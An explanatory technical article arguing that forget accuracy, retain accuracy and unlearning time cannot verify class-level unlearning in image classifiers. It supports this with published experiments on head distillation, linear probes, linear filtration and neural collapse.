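# Why retain accuracy, forget accuracy and unlearning time cannot verify that a model has unlearned a class

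## What class-level unlearning is and what the three usual metrics measure

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a model already trained on it. A classifier gives each input one label from a fixed list. Class-level unlearning changes a trained classifier so that it behaves as if one of those labels, and every training example with it, had never existed. For example, if a network sorts photographs into ten kinds of object and its owner wants to remove "airplane", the result should resemble a network trained only on the other nine.

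Researchers mostly study class-level unlearning on small public image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has the same number in a hundred classes. The network is often ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. Researchers usually report how often the changed network still labels the deleted class correctly (forget accuracy), how well it labels the other classes (retain accuracy), and how long the change took (unlearning time).

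### Why anyone deletes a class

The first motive for unlearning was data protection law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and similar laws elsewhere let people demand the erasure of their personal data. *Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) points out that deleting the records from storage is not enough, because an attacker can still extract information about them from the trained model. An erasure request usually concerns a few records, but it becomes a request to delete a class when one person is one class. *How Secure Is Forgetting?* (Muhammed Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of face recognition, where the system treats each face as a separate class. If a user leaves the service and wants their facial data removed, the model must unlearn a whole class.

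The other motive is bad data. Some training examples are mislabeled, outdated or biased, and an attacker may have planted others. Here the owner mainly wants the model to stop giving certain answers and may not care whether a trace of the data survives. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) argues that "forgetting" therefore has no single definition, and that the right measure of it depends on the purpose.

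Deleting a class differs from deleting examples scattered through the training set. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Kurmanji and colleagues tested two requests to forget images from class 5, one covering every training image of the class and the other only 100 of them. After the smaller deletion, the label stays in use and thousands of similar images still support it, whereas deleting the whole class leaves no training images of it and no further use for the label. What counts as a good score therefore depends on which kind of deletion was requested.

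### Two parts of a classifier, three models to compare

A neural classifier works in two stages. The encoder turns an image x into a vector of numbers, its features h(x). The output layer turns the features into one raw score per class, the logits, and the classifier answers with the class whose logit is highest. Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, a paper that combines unlearning with the learning of new tasks, write the whole as

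f(x) = W h(x),

where W is a table of weights with one row for each class. In ResNet-18 the features number 512, so the row for "airplane" has 512 weights out of roughly eleven million in the network. Whatever else the network learned from airplane photographs sits in the encoder, largely mixed with what it learned from other photographs. Vahedifar and colleagues scored every weight by how strongly it affected the loss (the training error) on the data to delete and on the data to keep. Weights that mattered mainly for the data to delete made up 0.06% of the network.

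Let D be the full training set, D_f the forget set and D_r the retain set, which is D without D_f. Let A be the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025), in *MUBox*, a framework for comparing 23 unlearning methods, then define the models in this way:

- original model: A(D)
- retrained model: A(D_r)
- unlearned model: U(A(D), D, D_f)

*Partially Blinded Unlearning* (Panda, Sourav and Prathosh A.P., 2024) defines the forget set for class-level unlearning as all training pairs (x, y) whose label y is the chosen class. The aim is for the unlearned model to perform like a model retrained without the forget set, on both the forget set and the remaining data.

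Retraining from scratch meets a deletion request by construction, since the new model never touches the forget set, but it takes a lot of computation. Approximate unlearning starts from the original model and tries to get close to the retrained one with a fraction of that computation. Because training involves chance (random starting weights, random order of examples), the formal definitions of "close" compare probability distributions over models rather than two particular networks. Xu and colleagues separate a strong version, in which the distributions of the internal weights nearly match, from a weak version, in which only the distributions of the final outputs do. The weak version is easier to reach, but they note that it gives no guarantee about the parameters inside the model.

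### The methods that recur

The simplest approach is fine-tuning, which continues training the original model on the retain set alone in the hope that the forget class fades. Gradient ascent changes the weights to increase the loss on the forget set. NegGrad+, a variant that Kurmanji and colleagues tuned as a baseline, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Random labelling gives each forget-set image a random wrong label and trains the model on the relabelled images.

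*SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds on random labelling. It first computes how strongly each weight affects the loss on the forget set. It then freezes the less sensitive weights, half of them by default, and trains the rest on randomly relabelled forget images together with correctly labelled retain images.

SCRUB, the method of Kurmanji and colleagues, keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a "teacher" and trains a second copy, the "student". Training keeps the student's output probabilities close to the teacher's on the retain set and moves them away from the teacher's on the forget set. It alternates between these two aims because pursuing both at once made the loss oscillate. Bad Teacher, as Panda and colleagues describe it, trains the student to match a competent teacher on the retain set and an untrained teacher with random weights on the forget set.

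All these objectives concern the network's labels, loss or probabilities, which are outputs. Training also updates the encoder, so the features may change substantially, but no term in any of the objectives requires them to stop separating the forget class from the others.

### The three formulas

Write k for the forget class and f(x) for the label the model gives to image x. Then

forget accuracy = (number of images in D_f with f(x) = k) / (number of images in D_f)

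retain accuracy = (number of images in D_r with f(x) equal to the true label) / (number of images in D_r)

unlearning time = time at which the unlearned model is ready − time at which U starts from the original model.

Vahedifar and colleagues use these definitions with some useful precision. Their unlearning time is wall-clock time, and it excludes both the training of the original model and the final evaluation. They define forget accuracy as accuracy on the forget set, and add that it "should not be minimized blindly", because the desired value depends on what is being deleted. Their main score is accordingly the absolute gap to the retrained model:

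gap = | forget accuracy of the unlearned model − forget accuracy of the retrained model |.

They also report a relearning test and membership inference attacks, which use a model's behaviour to guess whether given data were in its training set, so current practice goes beyond the three usual metrics. After running their 23 methods, Li and colleagues similarly concluded that no single metric captured effectiveness, efficiency and how useful the model remained.

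### Conventions that change the numbers

Papers report the same result in different ways. Fan and colleagues report "unlearning accuracy", which is 100% minus forget accuracy, so a high figure is good when a class is the target. Li and colleagues use "Forgetting Accuracy" to mean the gap to the retrained model, so a low figure is good. Muhammed Shafi K. P. and colleagues report a "forgetting rate", which is 1 minus the ratio of accuracy after unlearning to accuracy before. In a CIFAR-10 test by Vahedifar and colleagues, the original ResNet-18 scored 93.90% on the forget class and averaged 22.07% after SalUn. That result is an unlearning accuracy of 77.93%, a gap of 22.07 points or a forgetting rate of 76.5%. The measures disagree more when the forget set is made up of scattered examples. SalUn's forget accuracy there was 96.25%, against 92.06% for the retrained model, so its unlearning accuracy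 of 3.75% suggests failure while its gap of 4.19 points suggests near success.

The accuracy metrics also depend on which images are used. Fan and colleagues compute forget and retain accuracy on training images and report test accuracy separately. Retain accuracy on training images is a lenient check. In their experiment deleting a random 10% of CIFAR-10, every method kept at least 97.7% accuracy on the remaining training images, while test accuracy ranged from 91.6% to 94.1%. For class deletion, readers also need to know whether test accuracy includes the forget class. That class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so a model that never predicts it cannot exceed 90% on the full test set, however accurate it is on the other classes.

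Papers are not always explicit about whether they measure accuracy on training or held-out images. In the table by Vahedifar and colleagues, the original ResNet-18 scores 100% on scattered CIFAR-100 training images but only 72.33% on a whole class. If the network fits its training images perfectly, it should also score near 100% on a class of them. The class-level scores were therefore probably measured on held-out images, although the paper defines the metric on the forget set.

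Some researchers measure unlearning time in seconds. Others count epochs (full passes through the data), which hides differences in how long each pass takes. Kurmanji and colleagues report how many times faster a method runs than retraining.

With these cautions, here are the forget accuracies, in per cent, that Vahedifar and colleagues obtained with ResNet-18, averaged over three runs:

| Model | CIFAR-10, whole class | CIFAR-10, scattered examples | CIFAR-100, whole class | CIFAR-100, scattered examples |
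|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.90 | 100.00 | 72.33 | 100.00 |
| Retrained | 0.00 | 92.06 | 0.00 | 69.58 |
| Fine-tuning | 26.23 | 97.43 | 36.33 | 99.89 |
| SalUn | 22.07 | 96.25 | 29.00 | 84.53 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 98.82 | 31.67 | 97.94 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.13 | 98.97 | 0.00 | 99.31 |

The averages hide some large differences between runs. SalUn's mean of 22.07% on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 38.22. Since there were three runs and none can score below zero, two must have scored zero and one about 66%. Rankings also differ between studies. Bad Teacher removes the class almost perfectly here, but Kurmanji and colleagues found that it forgot poorly in all their applications. They had to write their own implementation because no code was available, which may explain some of the disagreement.

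### Why zero is necessary but not sufficient

The retrained model scores zero on the forget class because it never learned to predict that label. Its output layer either has no row for class k or has one whose logit training only pushed down, because no training example had label k. An unlearned model that matches the retrained one must therefore also score zero, so a forget accuracy clearly above zero shows that the two models do not match.

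A model can score well on all three metrics without having unlearned the class. Suppose the original model is changed only by setting the logit of class k to minus infinity before it picks the highest logit. It can no longer answer k, so its forget accuracy is exactly zero. Any retain image that the original model labelled correctly keeps its label, because the correct class still has the highest logit. Any retain image that it wrongly labelled k gets the runner-up label, which may be correct. Retain accuracy therefore cannot fall, and it may rise slightly. The unlearning time is negligible because the change takes one line of code and no training.

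This model gets ideal scores on all three metrics, but its encoder weights are identical to the original's, and anyone who removes the extra line recovers the original model. Vahedifar and colleagues make the same point about the teacher in their own system, whose output they mask for the deleted classes: "Masking removes the deleted classes' output mass, not their training influence." They explain that the teacher was trained on the forget set, which still affects the relative probabilities it assigns to the remaining classes.

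If SCRUB or Bad Teacher amounted to a mask, the three metrics would not reveal it, and researchers have since built models that exploit this gap. The argument does not show that either method is a mask, and serious methods do change weights throughout the network.

Forget accuracy is a weaker requirement than even the weak unlearning of Xu and colleagues, which compares whole distributions of outputs. Forget accuracy checks only whether the top label is k. On CIFAR-10, a deleted airplane image can receive any of nine other labels, and all nine count the same, whether or not the retrained model would have chosen them.

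### Scattered examples have a different target

When the forget set is a random sample, forget accuracy should be close to test accuracy, not zero. The retrained model has never seen the deleted images, but it has seen many like them, so it should label them about as well as any new image. Fan and colleagues' results fit this closely. With a random 10% of CIFAR-10 deleted, the retrained model labelled 94.76% of the deleted images and 94.26% of the test images correctly. With half the data deleted, it labelled 92.09% and 91.72% correctly. A method that drove forget accuracy to zero here would have damaged the model and made the deleted images conspicuous.

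For privacy, Kurmanji and colleagues want the error on the forget set to be as high as the retrained model's and no higher, because an unusually poor result on an image can reveal that somebody asked for its deletion. For removing a bias, they want the highest error possible, since the model should never repeat the unwanted answer. When the forget set is made up of scattered examples, these aims require different error rates, and SCRUB has an optional step that returns to an earlier stage of unlearning if the error has risen too far. When the forget set is a whole class, both aims require an error of 100%, because the retrained model's error is already that high. The same perfect score therefore counts as success both for an owner who only wanted to suppress the answer and for one who promised to remove the data's influence.

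Kurmanji and colleagues added a simple membership inference attack for the privacy case. After a whole class was deleted from a ResNet, the attacker guessed correctly 52.2% of the time for SCRUB and 54.0% for Bad Teacher, compared with 49.3% for the retrained model and 71.1% for the original. Chance is 50%, so by that test both methods come close to retraining. But the attack uses only the model's loss on each image, so it too measures only the model's output.

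Comparing forget accuracy with the retrained model's gives it the right target, but it still isn't a reliable test. Vahedifar and colleagues deleted scattered CIFAR-100 examples from a smaller convolutional network, then ran a stronger attack that tries to tell the unlearned model from the retrained one on each example. A score of 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation. SalUn's forget accuracy was 74.81%, only about five points from the retrained model's 69.50%, yet the attack scored 89.45. Their own method's forget accuracy was 26 points from the retrained model's, but the attack scored only 55.10. Vahedifar and colleagues have an interest in that comparison, but the mismatch between the two measures is large enough to take seriously. It also appears when scattered examples are deleted, where forget accuracy has a sensible, non-zero target.

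### What each metric does establish

A forget accuracy near zero means that the model will rarely give the forget class as its top label for pictures of that class. This may be most of what matters to an owner who wants the model to stop giving a harmful or outdated answer. Forget accuracy is also good for detecting failure. SCRUB's 31.67% on a CIFAR-100 class is enough to conclude that the deletion did not work. That conclusion relies on a model retrained without the class as the reference, and some researchers doubt that this reference is suitable, since a network that never saw a class can sometimes still recognise it.

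Retain accuracy measures whether the deletion damaged the model's performance on the remaining classes. Without it, a network with scrambled weights could pass as successfully unlearned. It does not directly measure anything about the forget class, and it can be perfect when nothing has been removed, as with the masked model above.

Unlearning time shows whether a method is worth using instead of retraining. In Fan and colleagues' 10% experiment, retraining took 43.29 minutes, SalUn 2.66 minutes and gradient ascent 0.13 minutes. Approximate unlearning exists because it can save this much time. But unlearning time does not measure how much the model has forgotten, and a very short run may leave many of the network's layers almost unchanged.

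## Changing only the output layer: the head-distillation experiment

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph of a car the logits 5.0 for automobile, 2.0 for truck and 0.5 for ship. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total, which here gives about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01. Now remove the automobile logit before this step. The two remaining probabilities become

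truck: e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.82

ship: e^0.5 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.18.

The model now answers "truck". Like the masked model described earlier, it has zero accuracy on the forget class, keeps its correct answers on the other classes and takes almost no time to make. The odds among the remaining classes also stay the same. Truck was about 4.5 times as probable as ship before the removal and still is. In general, if the original model gives class j the probability p_j and k is the forget class, masking gives each remaining class j the probability p_j / (1 − p_k).

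This filter sits outside the network, whereas published unlearning methods retrain weights, so one could fairly object to the comparison. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) answered that objection in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, first posted in 2024, by training the filter into the weights. They call the procedure head distillation, where the "head" is the output layer.

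### Training the mask into the weights

Head distillation uses two copies of the original model, a fixed teacher and a student. Jeon and colleagues set the teacher's forget-class logit to minus infinity, as in the calculation above. They froze the student's encoder and trained only its output layer, on the full training set, to reproduce the teacher's masked probabilities. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the output layer has 5,130 adjustable numbers, made up of 512 weights and one constant (the bias) for each of the 10 classes.

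The training loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If p̃_j is the teacher's masked probability for class j and q_j is the student's, the loss on one image, in the form usual for distillation, is

loss = Σ p̃_j log(p̃_j / q_j), summed over the classes other than k.

The loss reaches zero only when the student gives the forget class no probability and matches the teacher on all the others. The student starts with the teacher's weights, so it has very little to learn. Lowering the forget class's bias far enough would almost be enough on its own, because it reduces the forget-class logit for every image and leaves the other logits unchanged.

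Existing class-unlearning methods may partly rely on the same shortcut. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) reports that they often depend heavily on shifts in the final layer's biases.

### How a model with an untouched encoder scored

Jeon and colleagues deleted one CIFAR-10 class from ResNet-18 and compared head distillation with other methods. The table gives times in minutes and all other results in per cent. "Attack rate" is the share of forget-set images that a membership inference attack classified as training images, and a rate closer to the retrained model's is better. The ℓ1-sparse method pushes many of the network's weights toward zero during unlearning.

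| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.00 | 100.00 | 95.64 | 10.64 | 154.56 |
| Head distillation | 0.00 | 100.00 | 95.22 | 2.05 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00 | 100.00 | 95.12 | 0.17 | 6.44 |
| Random labelling | 0.07 | 100.00 | 95.66 | 0.00 | 3.09 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 99.06 | 93.10 | 25.37 | 4.00 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 0.00 | 99.93 | 94.90 | 1.56 | 2.96 |
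| SalUn | 0.01 | 100.00 | 95.42 | 0.01 | 3.54 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 100.00 | 95.37 | 19.73 | 3.49 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.10 | 99.99 | 94.99 | 68.17 | 4.64 |

On the three usual metrics, head distillation is as good as anything in the table. It forgot the class perfectly, kept every retain-set label and finished in 6.2 seconds, about 30 to 60 times faster than the five methods in the main comparison (fine-tuning, random labelling, gradient ascent, ℓ1-sparse and SalUn) and some 1,500 times faster than retraining. Its test accuracy was 0.42 points below the retrained model's. (Since these test accuracies exceed 90%, they must exclude the deleted class.)

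More surprisingly, head distillation also did well on measures meant to catch what accuracy misses. Its attack rate differed from the retrained model's by 8.59 points, the smallest gap in the main comparison. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares a model's output probabilities with the retrained model's and is zero when they are identical. Head distillation scored 0.519 on this measure, second to ℓ1-sparse at 0.469, while SalUn scored 0.731.

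The car photograph helps to explain the attack result. The attack uses entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities, because a network is usually very confident about images it trained on. Masking turns one confident answer of 0.94 into a split of 0.82 and 0.18, which nearly doubles the entropy from 0.25 to 0.48. On the original model, the attack classified 91.50% of the forget-set images as training images. Replacing only the output layer reduced that to 2.05%, although the network still computes exactly the same features from those images.

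Head distillation came first in the attack comparison, but it was not close to the retrained model, with a gap of 8.59 points. A model on which the attack flagged no images would have had a gap of only 10.64. In the longer list of methods that Jeon and colleagues tested, their own method and two that update the last ten layers came closer to the retrained model than head distillation did. The result shows that a method can leave the encoder unchanged and still finish ahead of SalUn, SCRUB and Bad Teacher on this test.

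The result also held at a larger scale. When Jeon and colleagues deleted five classes of ImageNet-1K, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes, from the 50-layer ResNet-50, head distillation took 4.75 minutes and retraining took 44 hours. Forget accuracy was zero, and test accuracy was 75.60% against the retrained model's 75.88%. The other methods found this harder:

| Model | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack rate | Time |
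|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.00 | 75.88 | 9.41 | 2,661.90 |
| Head distillation | 0.00 | 75.60 | 7.12 | 4.75 |
| SalUn | 10.33 | 75.54 | 0.50 | 793.82 |
| SCRUB | 0.72 | 76.51 | 7.42 | 426.04 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.99 | 73.42 | 69.13 | 211.52 |

Someone choosing among these four unlearning methods by forget accuracy and time would pick the one that leaves the encoder exactly as it was.

Head distillation works less well when the deleted images are spread across classes. With 500 images deleted from each CIFAR-10 class, it came within 0.3 points of the retrained model's forget accuracy and within 2.4 points of its attack rate, but its test accuracy fell to 92.80%, compared with 95.26% after retraining. When a whole class is deleted, changing only the output layer loses almost no accuracy because a single logit represents that class.

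### Fitting a new output layer to the old features

Head distillation keeps the original encoder, so the features necessarily survive. Jeon and colleagues tested whether they also largely survive in methods that do update the encoder. They discarded each model's output layer, froze its encoder and trained a new output layer from random starting weights. For training, they used a random 2% of the full training set, or 1,000 images, about 100 of which would belong to the deleted class. They then measured accuracy on test images of that class.

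The new output layer recognised at most 41% of them with the retrained model's encoder, but more than 82% with the encoders of Bad Teacher, SalUn and random labelling. All three of these methods had forget accuracies of 0.10% or less in the table above. SCRUB ranked beside the retrained model, at the low end of the comparison.

The retrained encoder had never processed an image of the deleted class, yet the test reached 41% accuracy with it, well above the 10% that guessing among ten classes would give. Some of the accuracy in this test therefore doesn't come from information left over from the forget set. The new output layer learns to recognise the class from the hundred or so labelled examples, using features the encoder developed for the other nine classes. The evidence against SalUn and Bad Teacher is the excess of more than 40 points over the retrained model. Without a retrained model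 for comparison, a tester could not separate the two contributions.

Jeon and colleagues also drew two-dimensional maps of the encoders' features. Images of the deleted class were scattered in the maps for the retrained model and gradient ascent, but they still formed a compact cluster in the maps for SalUn and random labelling, much as they did in the original model's. Such maps can distort distances and are weak evidence alone, but these agree with the recovered accuracies. The researchers then built a layer-by-layer measure of what the encoder retains.

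*ESC Erasing Space Concept for Knowledge Deletion* (2025) reports the same pattern from separate experiments. Existing methods mainly modified the classification head rather than the feature extractor, and training a new head on the frozen extractor recovered much of the lost performance. A feature can stay usable even after training has changed the encoder's weights, because an output layer needs little from the geometry of the features to find a class.

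Masking can still be part of a method that aims for real unlearning. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) proposes such a method, which also masks the forget-class logits and distils from a frozen copy of the model. This training can change the encoder if the encoder's weights are not frozen. But one of the paper's scores, H-Mean, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the remaining classes' test images and the drop in accuracy on the forget class's test images. Head distillation would come close to the maximum H-Mean, because forget-class accuracy falls to zero and accuracy on the remaining classes hardly changes. A high H-Mean therefore cannot establish whether the encoder has changed.

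### Weak unlearning, strong unlearning and linear filtration

It was already clear some years earlier that a model could appear to have forgotten a class without having done so. In *Machine Unlearning: Linear Filtration for Logit-based Classifiers*, Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020) studied class deletion for cases such as biometrics, where one person owns all the data of a class. They proposed weak unlearning, which requires only a model's outputs to match those of a retrained model. This relaxes what later work calls strong unlearning, which requires the whole model to match. Their weak definition compares the distributions of the two models' logits for a random input. Baumhauer and colleagues thought strong unlearning might be out of reach for neural networks, since nobody understands well how a network stores information, and they offered weak unlearning as a realistic goal.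 Jeon and colleagues observe that researchers have since come to use it as a practical substitute for strong unlearning.

Linear filtration, the method that Baumhauer and colleagues proposed, aims at weak unlearning and changes only the output layer. First, compute the average logit vector a_j over some images of each class j. Then find the matrix F that does two things:

- for each remaining class j, F turns a_j into the same vector without its k-th entry;
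- for the forget class, F turns a_k into a chosen vector z.

The final step is to replace the output weights W with the product FW and delete W. The filter is then part of the network, so nobody can remove it by deleting a line of code. The method requires little more than running the model on a few images, and ten per class already worked fairly well.

The effect of F depends on z. If z is a_k without its k-th entry, F only removes the forget class's row from W. Baumhauer and colleagues call this the naive method, and it is a permanent version of the mask from the car example. They prefer normalisation, which adds one constant to every entry of that z so that their average matches the average of the remaining classes' entries.

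To test both versions, they trained 100 small convolutional networks on all of CIFAR-10 and 100 more without the class "airplane". They applied each version to the first hundred, then trained a detector to tell from the logits for a single image whether the model had been trained on airplanes. They scored the detector by its advantage, which is twice its accuracy minus one, so 0 means guessing and 1 means always correct. On airplane images, a nearest-neighbour detector had an advantage of 0.609 against the naive method, or about 80% correct answers, and 0.146 against normalisation, or about 57%. Yet the two versions gave the same label to every test image, so both had an accuracy of 69.2% and no accuracy metric could have separated them.

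The two versions give identical labels because, for any image, the normalised logits are the naive logits with the same number added to each. This shift doesn't change the softmax output, so the probabilities are identical too. The naive method was easier to detect only because of the overall level of its raw logits, which a user who receives only probabilities never sees. This favours masking more than the figure of 80% suggests, since masked probabilities in these small networks seem to have been fairly hard to tell from a retrained model's.

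Results were less encouraging for faces, the motivating case. After Baumhauer and colleagues deleted four of the 40 people in a face dataset, normalisation reduced the same detector's advantage only from 0.467 to 0.381. They also tried to reconstruct a deleted person's face from a toy model of four people. The reconstruction was about as good after the naive cut as before, but normalisation visibly disrupted it. They judged the reconstructions by eye and left a closer study to later work.

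### When matching outputs is enough

One can accept all of this and still defend output-layer methods when users can only submit an image and read the answer. These users cannot attach a different output layer to the encoder, so what it could support with one is of no use to them. If an owner wants a photo service to stop giving an outdated label, head distillation achieves this in six seconds. Even for privacy, a model whose outputs had the same distribution as a retrained model's would reveal no more through its answers than the retrained model does.

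The argument is sound, but its condition is hard to meet. Zero forget accuracy is not enough, because the remaining classes' scores can reveal a deleted class even when the top label does not. A service that returns raw logits also reveals more than one that returns probabilities, as the linear-filtration experiment shows.

The defence fails once someone can access the layers before the output layer. Jeon and colleagues point to openly released models, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion and the language model LLaMA, which many people download and fine-tune. Users routinely replace the output layer of a classifier released this way, and the 2% experiment is roughly what an ordinary user would do to adapt it to a new task. Some services also expose features without releasing the full model, returning them for customers to use in search or in their own classifiers. *ESC Erasing Space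 Concept for Knowledge Deletion* warns that users can still draw on the deleted knowledge through these features, and that malicious users can extract private information from them.

Weak unlearning also fails when the duty is to delete data, not just to keep it from affecting the outputs. Baumhauer and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately dishonest procedure. A company keeps the original model, trains a second one without the deleted data, stores both as one system and answers every query with the second. The outputs are exactly those of a retrained model, so the system satisfies weak unlearning even though the company has deleted nothing. They conclude that the weak definition applies only to parties acting in good faith, and they leave it to legal scholars to decide whether their own method would satisfy the right to be forgotten.

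## Why the output layer is enough: linear probes and the geometry of features

Jeon and colleagues froze an encoder and fitted a new output layer to it, a test called a linear probe. Their head-distillation experiment had shown that changing the output layer alone can satisfy the usual metrics. It left open how far ordinary unlearning methods, which can change every weight, reach their zero scores in the same way. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, studied this question by combining linear probes with a theory of how trained networks arrange their features.

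### Two tests for a class in the features

A linear probe's scores are V h(x) + c, where V and c are the newly trained weights and constants, so its boundaries in feature space are always flat. The probe has little capacity to learn what an airplane looks like, so if it recognises airplanes, the features must already come close to separating them from everything else. Gao and colleagues trained their probes on the full dataset and measured accuracy on test images.

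Nearest-class-centre classification needs no training. The tester averages the features of each class's labelled images to get a class mean μ_j, then gives each new image the label of the closest mean. This is also a linear classifier, as expanding the squared distance shows:

‖h(x) − μ_j‖² = ‖h(x)‖² − 2 μ_j·h(x) + ‖μ_j‖².

The first term is the same for every class, so the closest mean is the one with the highest value of μ_j·h(x) − ‖μ_j‖²/2. This is an output layer whose weights are the class means. If this layer recognises the forget class and the model's own output layer does not, the problem is in the model's output weights, not its features.

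### What survived in the features

Gao and colleagues used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the deeper ResNet-50 for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. They deleted one or three classes from CIFAR-10, one or ten from CIFAR-100, and one or twenty from Tiny-ImageNet. For one-class deletion on CIFAR-10, they deleted each of the ten classes in turn and averaged the results.

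Besides the methods already described, they tested UNSIR and SVD. UNSIR trains the model on noise designed to maximise its error on the forget class, then repairs it with retain data. SVD involves no training. It estimates which directions in the features belong to the forget class and suppresses them in the weights. The one-class CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Forget class, linear probe | Forget class, nearest centre |
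|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 93.98 | 94.02 | 93.99 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.26 | 47.67 | 89.71 | 89.63 |
| Random labelling | 92.93 | 0.00 | 92.49 | 80.25 |
| SalUn | 93.19 | 0.00 | 92.57 | 93.70 |
| SCRUB | 91.37 | 0.00 | 74.79 | 55.30 |
| NegGrad+ | 92.85 | 0.00 | 67.09 | 52.00 |
| UNSIR | 91.84 | 0.48 | 85.29 | 62.72 |
| SVD | 92.02 | 0.00 | 61.80 | 34.54 |

After random labelling or SalUn, the model never gave the right label to a forget-class image, yet a probe on the same features was right about 92% of the time, less than two points below the original. With SalUn, the forget class also clustered around its mean about as tightly as before. SCRUB and NegGrad+ disturbed the features much more. Their probe accuracies are still high, but they fall below the 77.35% that Gao and colleagues measured for the retrained model, so unlike SalUn's 15-point excess, they are not evidence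 of leftover information.

Probe accuracy also stayed close to the original model's on larger datasets and when several classes were deleted. Each pair below lists forget accuracy, then probe accuracy.

| Classes deleted | Original | SalUn | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, three | 93.94 / 94.00 | 0.00 / 89.63 | 0.00 / 78.23 |
| CIFAR-100, one | 74.40 / 75.00 | 0.00 / 77.80 | 0.20 / 72.40 |
| CIFAR-100, ten | 75.88 / 75.90 | 0.06 / 72.66 | 0.32 / 66.92 |
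| Tiny-ImageNet, one | 58.80 / 60.80 | 0.40 / 55.60 | 1.20 / 56.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, twenty | 66.02 / 66.08 | 3.40 / 56.52 | 5.48 / 56.90 |

SalUn's 77.80% on a single CIFAR-100 class is above the original model's 75.00%, but the difference is probably noise, because the average covers only five classes and has a standard deviation of 16 points.

Gao and colleagues tracked these measures during a random-labelling run on the CIFAR-10 class "airplane". Forget accuracy dropped to nearly zero within the first few updates, but the probe and nearest-centre accuracies remained almost unchanged until the end of the run. Training after those first updates did little to remove the class from the features, so stopping too early probably doesn't explain why these methods leave it there.

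### Neural collapse

The explanation that Gao and colleagues offer starts from a regularity called neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. It appears late in training, when the error on the training images is close to zero, and it has four parts:

- the features of each class gather at the class mean;
- the class means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and spread out as evenly as possible;
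- each class's row of output weights points in the same direction as its class mean;
- the output layer gives the same answers as the nearest-class-centre rule.

When K class means are spread as evenly as possible, the cosine of the angle between any two of them is −1/(K − 1). Three means therefore lie 120 degrees apart, and ten lie about 96 degrees apart. The means also add up to zero.

Gao and colleagues measured the third property by scaling a class's output weights and its centred mean to length one and taking the distance between them, which is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. After unlearning, this distance barely changed for the retain classes but grew substantially for the forget class. The forget-class images still cluster together, but the class's output weights no longer point toward them, a change that Gao and colleagues call feature-classifier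 misalignment.

### Why gradient ascent turns the weights around

Gao and colleagues then proved that this is what one should expect from gradient ascent if the class means stay fixed. They analysed a loss with three parts: the ordinary loss on the retain classes, minus the loss on the forget class, plus a penalty of strength λ on large weights. In a collapsed network, every training image sits at its class mean, so only the output weights remain to be found. Setting the gradient to zero gives, for the forget class k,

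λ w_k = −(1 − p − q/(K − 1)) μ_k,

where p is the probability the model still gives class k at the forget mean, and q is the probability it gives class k at a retain mean. The 1 − p comes from gradient ascent, which lowers the forget class's score on its own images. The q term comes from the retain images, which push w_k away from the other means. Because all the means add up to zero, that amounts to a small push back toward μ_k. As long as the bracket is positive, w_k points exactly away from the mean it used to match.

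The retain classes' weights change less. Gradient ascent also raises their scores on forget-class images, so each one's weights become a mixture of its own mean and a little of the forget mean, α μ_i + β μ_k. The forget class's weights are at 180 degrees to its mean, and no other class's weights can be as far away, so a model that ranks classes by the angle between weights and features cannot choose the forget class for a forget-class image.

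The three-class example of cars, trucks and ships makes this concrete. Let the means be three unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that each has a product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others. The original output weights equal the means. After unlearning "car", suppose the weights are

car: −0.9 μ_car

truck: 0.9 μ_truck + 0.1 μ_car

ship: 0.9 μ_ship + 0.1 μ_car.

For an image at the car mean, the car score is −0.9 × 1 = −0.9, and the truck score is 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.35. For an image at the truck mean, the truck score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85, and the car score is −0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.45. The full set of scores is:

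| Features at | Car score | Truck score | Ship score | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car mean | −0.90 | −0.35 | −0.35 | truck or ship |
| Truck mean | 0.45 | 0.85 | −0.50 | truck |
| Ship mean | 0.45 | −0.50 | 0.85 | ship |

The model never predicts "car" but still labels every truck and ship correctly, so forget accuracy is zero and retain accuracy is perfect. The three class means have not moved, however, so the nearest-centre rule still labels every car correctly. A linear probe only has to point the car weights back at μ_car to recover the class.

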